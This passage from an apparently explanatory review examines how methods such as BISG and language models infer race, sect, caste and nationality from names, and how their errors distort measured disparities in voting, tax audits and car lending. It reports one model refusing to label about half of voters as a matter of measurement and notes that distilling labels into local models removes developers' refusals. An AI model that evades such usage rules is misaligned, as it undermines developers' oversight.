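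Together these results make it unlikely that the models are looking up voters. The models may recognise local officials, however, because local news and campaign websites often make an official's race clear. Gemini was right for 90.4% of a sample of 1,000 American local officials, compared with 88.8% for a method that combines names with photographs. Its accuracy fell by nine points when Dasanaike left out the official's city, but by only one point when he left out a voter's county. This may be because the city helps the model to recognise the person. But Dasanaike points out that Gemini's lead over BISG was smaller for officials than for voters, whereas recognition should make it larger.

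### Wording and refusals

The January study tried six versions of the prompt on 300 Florida voters, and accuracy ranged from 75.7% with a minimal prompt to 81.3% with a detailed one. Dasanaike concluded from this 5.6-point spread that the method was reasonably robust to wording. The October test, with five models and 2,000 voters, supports that conclusion for Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy varied by 3.6 points, but not for the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.9% with the standard prompt to 7.2% with the minimal one because, for 1,842 of the 2,000 voters, it either declined to answer or gave a group outside the permitted categories, and Dasanaike counted these as errors. Adding five labelled examples to the standard prompt also lowered its accuracy, to 47.8%, mostly for the same reason.

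A prompt can also include other facts about a person. In January, adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, or only six more people out of 300. Age, sex and postcode made even less difference. Adding party registration is also risky, because if a researcher uses party to guess race and then compares how different races vote, part of the result comes from having used party in the guess.

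Some models refuse to label some names. Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of the North Carolina voters in their study. It explicitly refused for about 21% and answered "Unknown" for about 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7%, and a small Qwen model that the researchers ran on their own computer labelled 95.6%.

Haiku was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure for any method in the study, largely because it labelled the easier cases. It labelled 62% of the voters whom surname-only BISG got right, but only 30.5% of those BISG got wrong. On the voters that both Haiku and pyethnicity labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often, at 90.0%. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of the sample with pyethnicity's highest confidence scores, its accuracy was 94.1%. An accuracy figure for a model that can decline to answer means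 little unless we also know how often it declined. The half of the voters that Haiku skipped was also not random, which matters to anyone who uses the labels to compare groups.

The wording of a request affects refusals as much as accuracy. One version made Haiku refuse for 99% of names. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, cut the share of voters Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%. Pipal and colleagues suggest that a request gets more refusals when it looks more like a question about an identifiable person. But Dasanaike's prompt for a test of 35 models also included the county, and two larger models from Haiku's developer, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled almost everyone and were right for about 80% of voters in Florida and North Carolina. So one model's refusal of one wording is not good evidence of how a developer's models will generally respond.

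### Probabilities and small local models

A one-word answer is a hard classification, which assigns each person to a single group and omits how likely the other groups were, which BISG's fractions show. Some language models can output a probability for each possible first word of their answer. These probabilities might substitute for BISG's fractions, but Gemini does not provide them and GPT-4o's are overconfident. Dasanaike measured calibration by the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of predictions that were right. In Florida the gap was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for BISG.

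It was only 0.03 for a simple statistical classifier that Dasanaike trained on labels from a language model. The classifier turns a name's embedding into a probability for each group and needs neither census tables nor voters' own answers. Part of its advantage over BISG may come from the sample, which contains as many Asian voters as White ones. BISG's probabilities reflect the actual mix of people in each county, so they will look badly calibrated in such a sample.

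Small language models can learn from a large one in the same way, a technique called distillation. Dasanaike had Gemini label 1,200 Florida voters, then further trained three small Qwen models on those labels and tested them on 300 other voters. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 7.3% to 75.7% accuracy. The starting figure is worse than random guessing, presumably because the model seldom returned a valid category before this training. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 79.7%, and Gemini scored 83.3% on the same voters. Training on the voters' self-reported race instead of Gemini's labels made little difference, so a researcher without self-reported data loses little accuracy by using a large model's guesses.

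In Lebanon, where the categories were religious sects, distillation worked less well. The best small model reached 62.0%, against 76.0% for Gemini.

These models run on an ordinary computer at no cost per name. The names never leave that computer, which matters to a hospital or bank that may not send its records to an outside company. Running locally also means that a developer's refusals and usage rules have no effect once someone has collected a thousand or so labels.

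### Religious sect and caste

Tests outside the United States show more clearly how much accuracy depends on the names themselves. The January study used 500 Lebanese voters from each of the seven largest sects. Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct sect for 64.3% of voters overall, but for 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 12.2% of those listed as Roman Catholic. In October the overall figure was 66.5%, and the lowest was 34.2%, for Greek Catholics.

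The "Roman Catholics" and "Greek Catholics" are apparently the same people. The Arabic name of their church contains the word *Rum*, which refers to the Byzantine, or Eastern Roman, Empire, so "Roman Catholic" is a literal but misleading translation. If the January prompt used that translation, Gemini was asked to identify members of the wrong church. The mistranslation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy for this group fell from 10.2% to 6.0% between the two studies. Greek Catholics and Greek Orthodox Christians also have similar names, and Gemini correctly identified only 43.2% of the Orthodox.

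Lebanon has no independent table of surnames by sect, so Dasanaike built one from the voter roll to run BISG, excluding each voter from the table used to classify them. Given the same regional information as the language models, BISG classified about 63% of voters correctly, close to Gemini and better than the other models. The language models' main advantage in Lebanon is that, like ℓBISG, they work without this surname data, which almost nobody has.

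The results for caste vary even more. Indian law sorts people into four categories for reserved jobs and seats: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. In samples with 75 people from each category, Gemini correctly classified 74.0% of names from Bihar land records in January and 75.3% in October. For village council heads in Rajasthan, it correctly classified 57.0% and 57.7%. The gap between the states is again due to the many surnames in Bihar that are explicit caste names.

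The totals hardly changed between the two studies, but the figures for individual categories did. In January Gemini seemed better at recognising Scheduled Tribes in Rajasthan (72.0%) than in Bihar (58.7%), the reverse of the overall pattern. By October the difference had almost disappeared (66.7% and 68.0%). Other models did much worse in Rajasthan. Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified 97.3% of people from Scheduled Tribes there, but only because it put nearly everyone in that category. Its overall accuracy was 27.3%, barely better than guessing.

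When asked to choose between Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe, Gemini was right for 130 of the 131 members of India's parliament who hold reserved seats. This is the least informative of the Indian results, because always answering "Scheduled Caste" would have been right for 64% of them, and the caste of a member who holds a reserved seat is public knowledge that may well be in the training text.

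Where no individual answers were available, Dasanaike added up a model's labels for a sample of voters and compared the totals with the census. Gemini's religious shares for India were off by 0.3 percentage points on average. In Uganda, it put 24.7% of voters in the largest ethnic group, the Baganda, compared with 16.5% in the census. In Costa Rica, it labelled 0.2% of voters Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census, because most Indigenous people there have Spanish names. It also estimated that 1.0% of Armenian voters were Yezidis, a religious and ethnic minority, close to the census figure of 1.2%. This match is weak evidence of accuracy because the samples contained only 500 to 1,000 names per country, so 1.0% is between five and ten people. Correct totals can also hide individual errors that cancel out.

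A researcher studying a new country usually has no true labels to check a model's answers against. Dasanaike suggests running several models and measuring how often they agree. Across eight settings, ranking by agreement among three models gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy. Agreement ranged from 90.4% for American officials to 30.7% for caste in Rajasthan. Low agreement is an inexpensive way to identify tasks where the models are too inaccurate to use. High agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate enough, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, such as putting doubtful names in the largest group.

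### Nationality

Predicting nationality means choosing among many more categories, several of which share a language. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with six conventional models on names from Wikipedia, covering 99 nationalities. The conventional models learned from 60,277 labelled examples. GPT-4.1-mini had no training on the labelled names and, with a simple prompt, was right for 75.9% of names. The best conventional model, which counts short sequences of letters, was right for 48.1%.

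More elaborate prompts had mixed effects. Asking the model to check its first answer raised accuracy to 77.6%, but asking it to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 70.9%. Accuracy fell to 61.9% when the model had to choose a continent, then a region, then a country, because it could not undo an early mistake.

Inoshita attributes the language model's lead to its knowledge of the world, but that knowledge may include facts about the people in the test, who have Wikipedia articles. Language models train on Wikipedia, and Inoshita, unlike Dasanaike, did not test for memorisation.

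Two other studies avoid famous people, and the language models scored lower in both. Seboe (2026), in *An analysis of ChatGPT's performance in predicting countries and regions of origin*, made up 2,515 names by randomly combining popular first names and surnames within each of 63 countries. In two rounds in November 2024, GPT-4o identified the country for about 70% of the names and the region for 95.8%. It did well for countries with a distinctive language, such as Japan, and less well for those that share English, French or Spanish. The test is easier than real life in one respect, because it includes no emigrants, no mixed families and few unusual names.

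In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) used researchers' names from a large database of academic publications. On a test with up to 50 names from each of 99 countries, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the correct country for 58.6% of names. Its accuracy rose to 75.3% when they merged the countries into 39 groups and to 79.1% with 12 groups, so many of its errors were confusions between neighbouring countries. A name like Andrey Ivanov, for example, is found in both Russia and Ukraine.

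#### How near is a near miss?

Calling a Belarusian Russian is a smaller mistake than calling her Brazilian, at least for someone studying broad patterns of migration. By the counts in Inoshita's paper, GPT-4.1-mini named the right region for 788 of the 1,831 names whose nationality it got wrong, or 43%. The figure for XLM-RoBERTa, one of the conventional models, was 41%, though it made far more errors. Inoshita argues that language models tend to make "near-miss" errors, in which the nationality is wrong but the region is right, and reports that GPT-4.1-mini named the right region 86.2% of the time even when it got the nationality wrong. But that figure includes all the names whose nationality it got right.

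The model's most common error was to label English people British, which it did 67 times. It also labelled 60 Tamils Indian and 46 Welsh people British. These three confusions account for almost a tenth of its errors, but they are not really mistakes about nationality. They arise because the list of "nationalities" mixes states with peoples who live in them.

Other errors show the difference between ancestry and citizenship. The model labelled Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, as Indian, which was probably right about his family's origins but wrong about his nationality. It also labelled Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, as French.

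Coarser categories usually make the task easier, but it seems better to ask the model for a country and group the answers afterwards than to ask for a region directly. When Inoshita asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose among 14 regions, it was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for nationalities. Grouping its nationality answers by region gave 86.2% accuracy. The model may have done worse when choosing regions directly because it didn't know where Inoshita drew the boundaries between them.

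#### Rare nationalities

Inoshita also divided the 99 nationalities into three equal groups by number of examples in the data. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 79.4% for the most common group and 72.5% for the least common, while XLM-RoBERTa's fell from 48.1% to 37.2%. But even nationalities in the least common group had at least 500 names each, because Inoshita left out the 74 with fewer. The study therefore provides little evidence about people from countries that are very small or have few names on Wikipedia.

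Ming and colleagues trained a classifier, NameBERT, on 1.34 million researchers' names, but ten countries, including Bhutan and North Korea, had fewer than 50 verified entries. To fill this gap, they asked GPT-5 to invent up to 5,000 plausible names for each of 57 poorly represented countries and added most of these to the training data. On a test set that included other names invented by GPT-5, accuracy for poorly represented countries rose from 28.2% to 77.3%. When all the test names belonged to real people, it rose only from 48.2% to 50.5%, so NameBERT had apparently learned mostly to recognize the kind of names GPT-5 invents for those countries.

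The labels are also a problem, because Ming and colleagues took each researcher's nationality from the country of their institution, so a Nigerian at a Canadian university counts as Canadian. They used GPT-4o to judge whether a sample of names was plausible for the assigned country, and it accepted about 95% of the names for East Asian countries but only about 60% for African ones. Some of those labels must be wrong, but GPT-4o may also have rejected some names because they were unfamiliar to it. Either way, low scores for African countries are hard to interpret, and using one language model to clean the data for testing another could hide errors that both make.

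NameBERT's main advantage is speed. It handled 1,831 names a second on a laptop, compared with about four or five for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 through their developers' online services. At those rates, a million names would take nine minutes instead of two or three days, and the online services would charge between $282 and $824. NameBERT usually picks the country where a name is most common. In its data, "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries, with 56.5% of the entries in China. The model predicts China with a probability of 55.3%, which is close to that share, but the label is wrong for the other 43.5% of entries.

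## Who is misclassified, and how the errors distort measured disparities

BISG correctly labelled 68.2% of the voters in the balanced Florida sample overall, but it recognised almost nine in ten White and Hispanic voters and fewer than half of Black and Asian voters. The table shows each method's recall for each group in Florida, in per cent, as Dasanaike reported it in October.

| Group | BISG | BISG with first and middle names | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
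|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Black | 48.8 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 81.7 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Asian | 48.5 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 72.8 |

The four methods are within five points of one another for White and Hispanic voters, so nearly all of Gemini's lead comes from Black and Asian voters. Other language models don't necessarily have that lead. GPT-4.1 mini had every voter's full name and county, but correctly identified almost the same share of Black voters as BISG did from surname and county alone.

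BISG mislabels non-White people as White more often than the reverse. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, applied it to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using surname, party registration and census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people). In Florida it labelled 6.7% of White voters as non-White but 24.7% of non-White voters as White. In North Carolina the figures were 6.9% and 31.6%. It also missed more than 99% of the voters who had chosen "Other". They made up only 2.7% of Florida's voters, and hardly any combination of surname and neighbourhood makes "Other" the most probable category. Assigning each person only the most probable category can therefore erase a small group from the results even if every probability is correct.

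### Why labels for small groups are often wrong

Recall does not count the people a method wrongly assigns to a group. Precision, the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, does count them, and it depends heavily on the group's size.

Among 100,000 North Carolina voters, 2,900 (2.9%) are Hispanic. By Argyle and Barber's figures, BISG correctly labels 76.3% of them, or about 2,210 people. It also wrongly labels 1.5% of the other 97,100 voters Hispanic, or about 1,460 people. That error rate is low, but it applies to so many people that only 60% of those labelled Hispanic are Hispanic. Even if BISG correctly labelled every Hispanic voter and made the same errors about the others, a third of its Hispanic labels would still be wrong.

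In Florida, BISG labels 3.7% of non-Hispanic voters Hispanic, more than twice its rate in North Carolina. Yet 82% of its Hispanic labels are correct, because 16.8% of Florida's voters are Hispanic.

Most tests of language models use balanced samples, which hide this problem. In Dasanaike's North Carolina sample, where a quarter of the voters were Hispanic, the published scores imply that about 94% of Gemini's Hispanic labels were right and that it gave the label to about 2% of non-Hispanic voters. At that rate, only about 56% of its Hispanic labels would be right in an electorate that is 2.9% Hispanic. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since a quarter of the sample was Asian and many Filipinos have Spanish surnames. Even so, anyone who plans to act on the labels should first calculate the precision for their own population.

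### Richer neighbourhoods, more errors

A Mary Johnson in Essex County had a 74% probability of being Black, while one in a county that is 90% White had a probability of about 9%. Assigning each person the most probable label therefore misclassifies every White Mary Johnson in Essex and every Black one in the other county. Argyle and Barber call these people "local minorities". The problem is worst for Black and White Americans because they share so many surnames.

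Black people in wealthy areas often have mostly White neighbours, so the errors vary with income. In Argyle and Barber's data, BISG misclassified roughly half of Black voters in tracts with a median income between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. It misclassified White voters most often in the poorest tracts. Well-off Black people are therefore often labelled White instead of Black, which distorts comparisons between the two groups on any outcome related to income.

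Dasanaike repeated the analysis in January for North Carolina, using larger areas based on postcodes. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest twentieth of the income range to over 65% in the richest. Dasanaike concluded that Gemini's error rate had no such gradient, although its relationship with income was close to statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The October study, which covered four states, revised that conclusion. In North Carolina, each extra $10,000 of neighbourhood income raised the odds that a Black voter would be labelled White by about 18% for BISG and about 7% for Gemini. Gemini's increase was also roughly half of BISG's in Alabama and South Carolina, but in Florida it was no smaller, at 11% compared with 9%. Other language models did better than Gemini in Florida. Averaged over Florida and North Carolina, all seven language models that Dasanaike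 tested had a smaller increase than BISG, and GPT-4o's was half of Gemini's.

Switching to a language model did not solve the problem for Hispanic voters. Both methods labelled them White more often in richer neighbourhoods, and in Alabama Gemini's gradient was slightly steeper than BISG's. Dasanaike explains this by saying that Hispanic people with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier places. If so, the error comes from the names themselves, and dropping the address won't remove it. Something similar may explain what remains of the gradient for Black voters. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Black Americans with more distinctively Black names were worse off on average. Argyle and Barber found that BISG missed about half of Asian voters at every income level.

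Argyle and Barber's remedy feeds BISG's probabilities into a second model, along with data about the person and the neighbourhood, and gives extra weight to classifying minority voters correctly. In Florida, it reduced the share of Black voters not identified as Black from 33.5% to 23.1%, but raised the equivalent share for White voters from 6.7% to 8.2%. Because the second model uses neighbourhood income and political activity to estimate race, a researcher who uses its estimates to study how income or political activity differs by race will partly find relationships that the model introduced.

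### People whose names mislead

Names are a particularly poor guide for some people within every group. Argyle and Barber found that minority women were especially hard to classify, which they attribute to surname changes at marriage and different rates of intermarriage. Dasanaike expects language models to be less accurate for multiracial people and people from assimilated families. For some people, none of the available labels is correct. Elzayn and colleagues needed only the categories Black and non-Black, and they counted everyone who reported more than one race as non-Black because their name tables did.

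The accuracy of inferring national origin from names varies by country. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, which tested a name-inference service on researchers' names, found that the service identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones. It recognised hardly any Latin American names, perhaps because the same Spanish names occur in some twenty countries.

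The tables behind a method can also be skewed. The usual American table of first names by race comes from mortgage applications. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* compares it with census data and finds that it has too many White and Asian people and too few Black and Hispanic people, probably because economic inequality and past discrimination keep many of them from applying. If such a table has too few Black people overall, it will understate the Black share of most first names. The study corrects for this by multiplying each group's counts by a factor that makes its total match the census.

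Researchers often discard uncertain predictions, keeping only people whose top probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but changes who is in the data. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that confidence thresholds reduced errors among the names that gender-guessing tools classified, but disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. In the tax data that Elzayn and colleagues used, 12.2% of taxpayers were Black according to the average probability, but only 4.4% had a 90% or higher probability of being Black. A study restricted to that 4.4% would leave out nearly two-thirds of Black taxpayers, and those it kept would mostly have distinctive names and live in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

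### Hard classification shrinks a gap

Suppose 2,000 people in one town apply for a loan, and the lender approves 80% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants, a true gap of ten percentage points. Based on their surnames, half of the applicants have a 75% probability of being Black and the other half have a 15% probability, and these probabilities exactly match the share of Black applicants in each half.

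Hard classification labels everyone as Black in the half that is 75% Black. A quarter of them are White, so the approval rate for people labelled Black is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 80 = 72.5%. It labels everyone as White in the half that is 15% Black, and their approval rate is 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 70 = 78.5%. The measured gap is six points instead of the true ten because each labelled group includes some applicants who belong in the other.

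Chasalow and colleagues proved in November 2026 that this holds in general for two groups in one place:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − error share among people labelled White − error share among people labelled Black)

Here that is 10 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.25) = 6. A better model of names would help only by reducing the error shares. Even perfect probabilities wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from rounding them.

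The proof assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome is unrelated to surname. In the example, Black applicants whom the analyst labels White must have the same 70% approval rate as other Black applicants. If those labeled White are richer and the lender approves them at a higher rate, the formula no longer holds.

The formula also applies to one place at a time, and pooling many places can change the result. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that the usual methods have been seen to exaggerate disparities, and show that threshold-based labels can make an estimate too high or too low. A gap can be exaggerated, for example, when a lender approves applicants of every race at lower rates in mostly Black neighbourhoods. BISG's "Black" group comes disproportionately from those neighbourhoods, so it has a lower approval rate than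 Black applicants as a whole.

Assigning each person the most probable label also distorts head counts. When Chasalow and colleagues did this for every Florida voter, the White share of the electorate came out 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead put the White share 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low, and reduced the average error over five categories from 2.3 points to 1.0.

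### Why probabilities can mislead as well

An alternative to hard classification is probability weighting, which counts each person fractionally towards every group, as the bank did with Maria Lee. To estimate the Black approval rate, an analyst multiplies each applicant's outcome (1 for approved, 0 for refused) by the probability that the applicant is Black, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the probabilities. This works well for counting the people in a group, but in the example town it gives a gap of only 3.6 points, which is further from the truth than the six points from hard classification.

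| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| Most probable label | 72.5% | 78.5% | 6.0 |
| Probability weighting | 73.5% | 77.1% | 3.6 |

Weighting fails here because it treats everyone with the same surname alike. Within the 75% half, every approval counts three-quarters towards the Black rate and one-quarter towards the White rate, whatever the applicant's race. This amounts to assuming that Black and White applicants with the same surname are approved at the same rate, so the measured gap reflects only the difference between the two halves of the town.

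Chen and colleagues showed that the bias of the weighted estimate depends on how strongly race is correlated with the outcome among people whose inputs to the method, such as surname and address, are the same. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same surname and address, weighting will underestimate the gap in refusal rates, however much data the analyst has.

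### Using surnames to solve for the rates

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). The method instead assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded traits. For example, White voters called Smith should be as likely to be Democrats as White voters called Thomas in the same area. Chasalow and colleagues' formula needs the same assumption.

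Under that assumption, each surname group gives an equation. If *b* is the Black approval rate in the example town and *w* the White one, then:

0.75*b* + 0.25*w* = 72.5

0.15*b* + 0.85*w* = 78.5

The only solution is *b* = 70 and *w* = 80, the true rates. Real data have thousands of surnames and a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as an approval rate below zero. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can share information between places.

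McCartan and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a disparity, using a million North Carolina voters whose race they knew. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher than the share of White voters. Weighting put the gap at 24.1 points, hard classification at 32.5 and BIRDiE at 48.5. All three used the same BISG probabilities, whose top label was right for almost 80% of voters, yet weighting missed more than half the gap.

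BIRDiE's assumption can fail too. McCartan and colleagues mention that "Asian" covers groups with different surnames and incomes, so an Asian person named Gupta is likely to earn more than the category's average. They suggest sorting surnames into finer groups, such as Japanese or Irish, and checking whether the estimate changes.

A more serious failure occurs when a decision-maker reacts to the name itself. Suppose the lender in the example treats Black and White applicants with the same surname identically, but approves fewer people whose surnames sound Black. The two approval rates could still be 72.5% and 78.5%, but then the weighted estimate of 3.6 points is correct and BIRDiE's ten points is far too high. The analyst can't tell from the data which description is true, and has to know how the lender makes decisions. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads applications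 on paper and sees only names and addresses. Weighting is appropriate in that case, and also when an algorithm makes the decisions, if the race estimate uses all the information the algorithm used.

### Better labels still leave a gap

Since language models make fewer errors for Black voters, their labels should distort measured disparities less. Dasanaike checked this in Florida and North Carolina by comparing each method's estimates with the true gaps. The table shows four of the 18 comparisons. Each gap is the minority group's percentage minus the percentage for White voters.

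| Gap with White voters | True gap | BISG | BISG with BIRDiE | Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, registered Democrat, Florida | 53.1 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 38.9 |
| Black, lives in a higher-income area, Florida | −28.6 | −12.4 | −40.0 | −24.1 |
| Hispanic, lives in a higher-income area, Florida | −3.5 | 3.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Asian, registered Democrat, North Carolina | 6.5 | −10.5 | 0.7 | −1.7 |

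Gemini's labels came closer to the actual gaps than uncorrected BISG in all four rows. They still understated the party gap for Black Floridians by more than a quarter and gave the gap for Asian voters in North Carolina the wrong sign. Dasanaike says BISG's errors shrink gaps towards zero, which is true of most comparisons but not all. BISG made Hispanic Floridians look more likely than White ones to live in a higher-income area, when they were less likely. It also doubled the advantage of Asian Floridians on the same measure, from 7.5 points to 15.0.

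BIRDiE did much better than Gemini's labels on party registration, with an average error of 5.4 points compared with 10.8. It did much worse on whether people live in a higher-income area, with an average error of 7.0 points compared with 2.4. But McCartan and colleagues advise letting the outcome vary from place to place, and Dasanaike ran BIRDiE without this, so the second result is evidence against the simplified version more than against the method.

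Good calibration did not guarantee good estimates either. The small classifier that Dasanaike trained on a language model's labels had well-calibrated probabilities, yet the party gaps estimated by weighting with them were off by 24.5 points on average. Dasanaike also used the probabilities to calculate intervals meant to reflect uncertainty about each person's race, but none of the six intervals for party registration contained the true gap. The intervals accounted for uncertainty in the individual predictions, but not for the bias that weighting introduces.

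### When no assumption is safe

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that analysts generally can't determine a disparity from names and addresses, even with unlimited data. They can instead report bounds, the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data.

Bounds calculated without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. In the example town, we know only how many people in each half got a loan. If as many approvals as possible went to White applicants, 94% of White applicants and 53% of Black applicants were approved. If as many as possible went to Black applicants, 58% of White applicants and 97% of Black applicants were approved. The gap could be anything from 41 points in favour of White applicants to 39 points in favour of Black applicants.

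Elzayn and colleagues studied racial disparities in American tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000, and they calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways.

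The first calculation, probability weighting, understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. This seemed likely because names and addresses don't fully capture racial differences in marriage and household structure, which affect the risk of an audit.

The second estimate came from a regression of audits on the probability of being Black, which relies on nearly the same reasoning as BIRDiE. It overstates the gap if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits. This also seemed likely, because people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and over part of the income range poorer people face more audits. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If one held and the other were reversed, both estimates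 would be too large or both too small, and the true gap would lie outside the range.

The researchers could check the conditions because North Carolina's voter file records race. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to it and found that both conditions held. This is good evidence but not proof, because just under half of the state's taxpayers had a unique match and the rest of the country may differ from North Carolina.

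The resulting range put the audit rate for Black taxpayers between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points above the rate for everyone else. The rate for all taxpayers was 0.54%. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The assumption-free bounds were too wide to show which group it audited more.

Part of the explanation is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. People who claim it face many audits, but even among them, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Simulations suggested that the main reason was a policy choice. In its main programme for auditing claimants, the IRS looks for wrongly claimed credits, which make up a larger share of the errors on Black claimants' returns, often because the children listed don't meet the rules. If the IRS had chosen which claimants to audit by total unreported tax,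 it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. This finding gives the IRS a specific policy to change, and reaching it didn't require knowing any individual taxpayer's race.

### From populations to persons

A count of Hispanic voters in North Carolina can be roughly accurate despite many wrong labels, provided the people whom BISG wrongly labels Hispanic roughly offset the Hispanic people it misses. The errors would not cancel out if an office used the same labels to decide who receives a benefit. The office would turn away almost a quarter of the Hispanic people entitled to the benefit, and four in ten of those it accepted would not be Hispanic. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, which infers researchers' origins from their names, reports figures only for whole communities.

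Errors that offset one another across a population can still affect the same person repeatedly. A Black man called Johnson who lives in a mostly White suburb gives the same name and address on every form, so every organisation that runs BISG on him will probably misclassify him as White.

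## Name-based proxies in lending and the law of credit discrimination

American car lenders know their customers' names and addresses but usually not their race, so anyone testing car loans for racial discrimination has to estimate the borrowers' race. In 2013 two federal agencies used BISG estimates to obtain $98 million from Ally Financial, one of the country's largest car lenders. The dispute over that case lasted until Congress intervened in 2018. In 2026 the CFPB withdrew the legal theory behind the case, but other laws still give lenders reasons to run the same tests.

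### How a fair-lending test works

A fair-lending test starts with a loan file, a table with one row per loan showing the price, the borrower's name and address, and the facts the lender used to set the price. In car lending, the test often concerns the dealer markup. When a customer borrows through a dealership, the lender reviews the application and quotes the dealer a "buy rate" that reflects the risk of default. The dealer can add a markup to that rate, up to a limit the lender sets, and keeps much of the extra interest.

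The analyst runs BISG on every name and address, then uses a regression to estimate how the markup changes with the probabilities:

markup = a + b × P(Black) + c × P(Hispanic) + d × P(Asian) + controls

The controls are other facts that could explain the price, such as the length of the loan. White borrowers are the comparison group, so *b* is the estimated price gap between Black and White borrowers with the same controls. To test approvals instead of prices, the analyst puts the chance of approval on the left-hand side.

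Suppose every borrower is either Black or White and all the controls are equal. Half the borrowers have a 10% probability of being Black and pay an average markup of 1.03 percentage points. The other half have an 80% probability and pay an average of 1.24 points. The markup rises by 0.21 points as the probability rises by 0.7, which amounts to 0.30 points for a rise from 0 to 1. The test therefore estimates that Black borrowers pay 0.30 percentage points (30 basis points) more than White ones.

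As in the tax-audit study, the regression gives the right gap only if, among borrowers of the same race, the outcome is unrelated to the probability. Probability weighting would give a gap of about 15 basis points from the same figures, so the choice of method could double or halve a settlement.

The choice of controls can matter even more. Suppose two dealers have equal numbers of customers. One adds 0.5 points to every loan, and its customers are four-fifths White and one-fifth Black. The other adds 1.5 points to every loan, and its customers are four-fifths Black and one-fifth White. Each dealer treats its own customers alike, but across the lender's portfolio Black borrowers pay an average of 1.3 points and White borrowers 0.7. The gap disappears if the analyst controls for dealer, which is correct when testing each dealer's conduct but not when testing the lender's policy of letting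 dealers set the markup.

Even a gap too large to be due to chance does not prove discrimination. Examiners normally show the gap to the lender, which can argue that the regression left out a legitimate reason for it.

### The Ally settlement

In March 2013 the CFPB issued a bulletin warning lenders that they could be liable under ECOA for racial gaps in dealer markups. The CFPB reasoned that a lender takes part in the credit decision when it sets the markup policy and buys the loan. It suggested that lenders monitor markups, restrict them or pay dealers another way, such as a flat fee.

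That December the CFPB and the Department of Justice announced their settlement with Ally. They estimated that since April 2011 Black borrowers had paid markups about 29 basis points higher than White borrowers, Hispanic borrowers about 20 basis points higher, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers about 22 basis points higher. The average extra cost was $200 to $300 over the life of a loan. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty, without admitting discrimination.

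The agencies argued that a neutral policy, which let dealers choose the markup and rewarded them for choosing a higher one, had a discriminatory effect. They did not have to show that anyone at Ally wanted minority customers to pay more.

Paying the borrowers was harder than estimating the gap, because someone had to decide which individuals were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The agencies had chosen BISG to measure groups, but they now used it to determine who got money. They used its probabilities to decide whom to contact and which borrowers had to confirm that they belonged to one of the groups. In early 2016 about 301,000 people received cheques for about 235,000 loans.

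### Objections to the estimates

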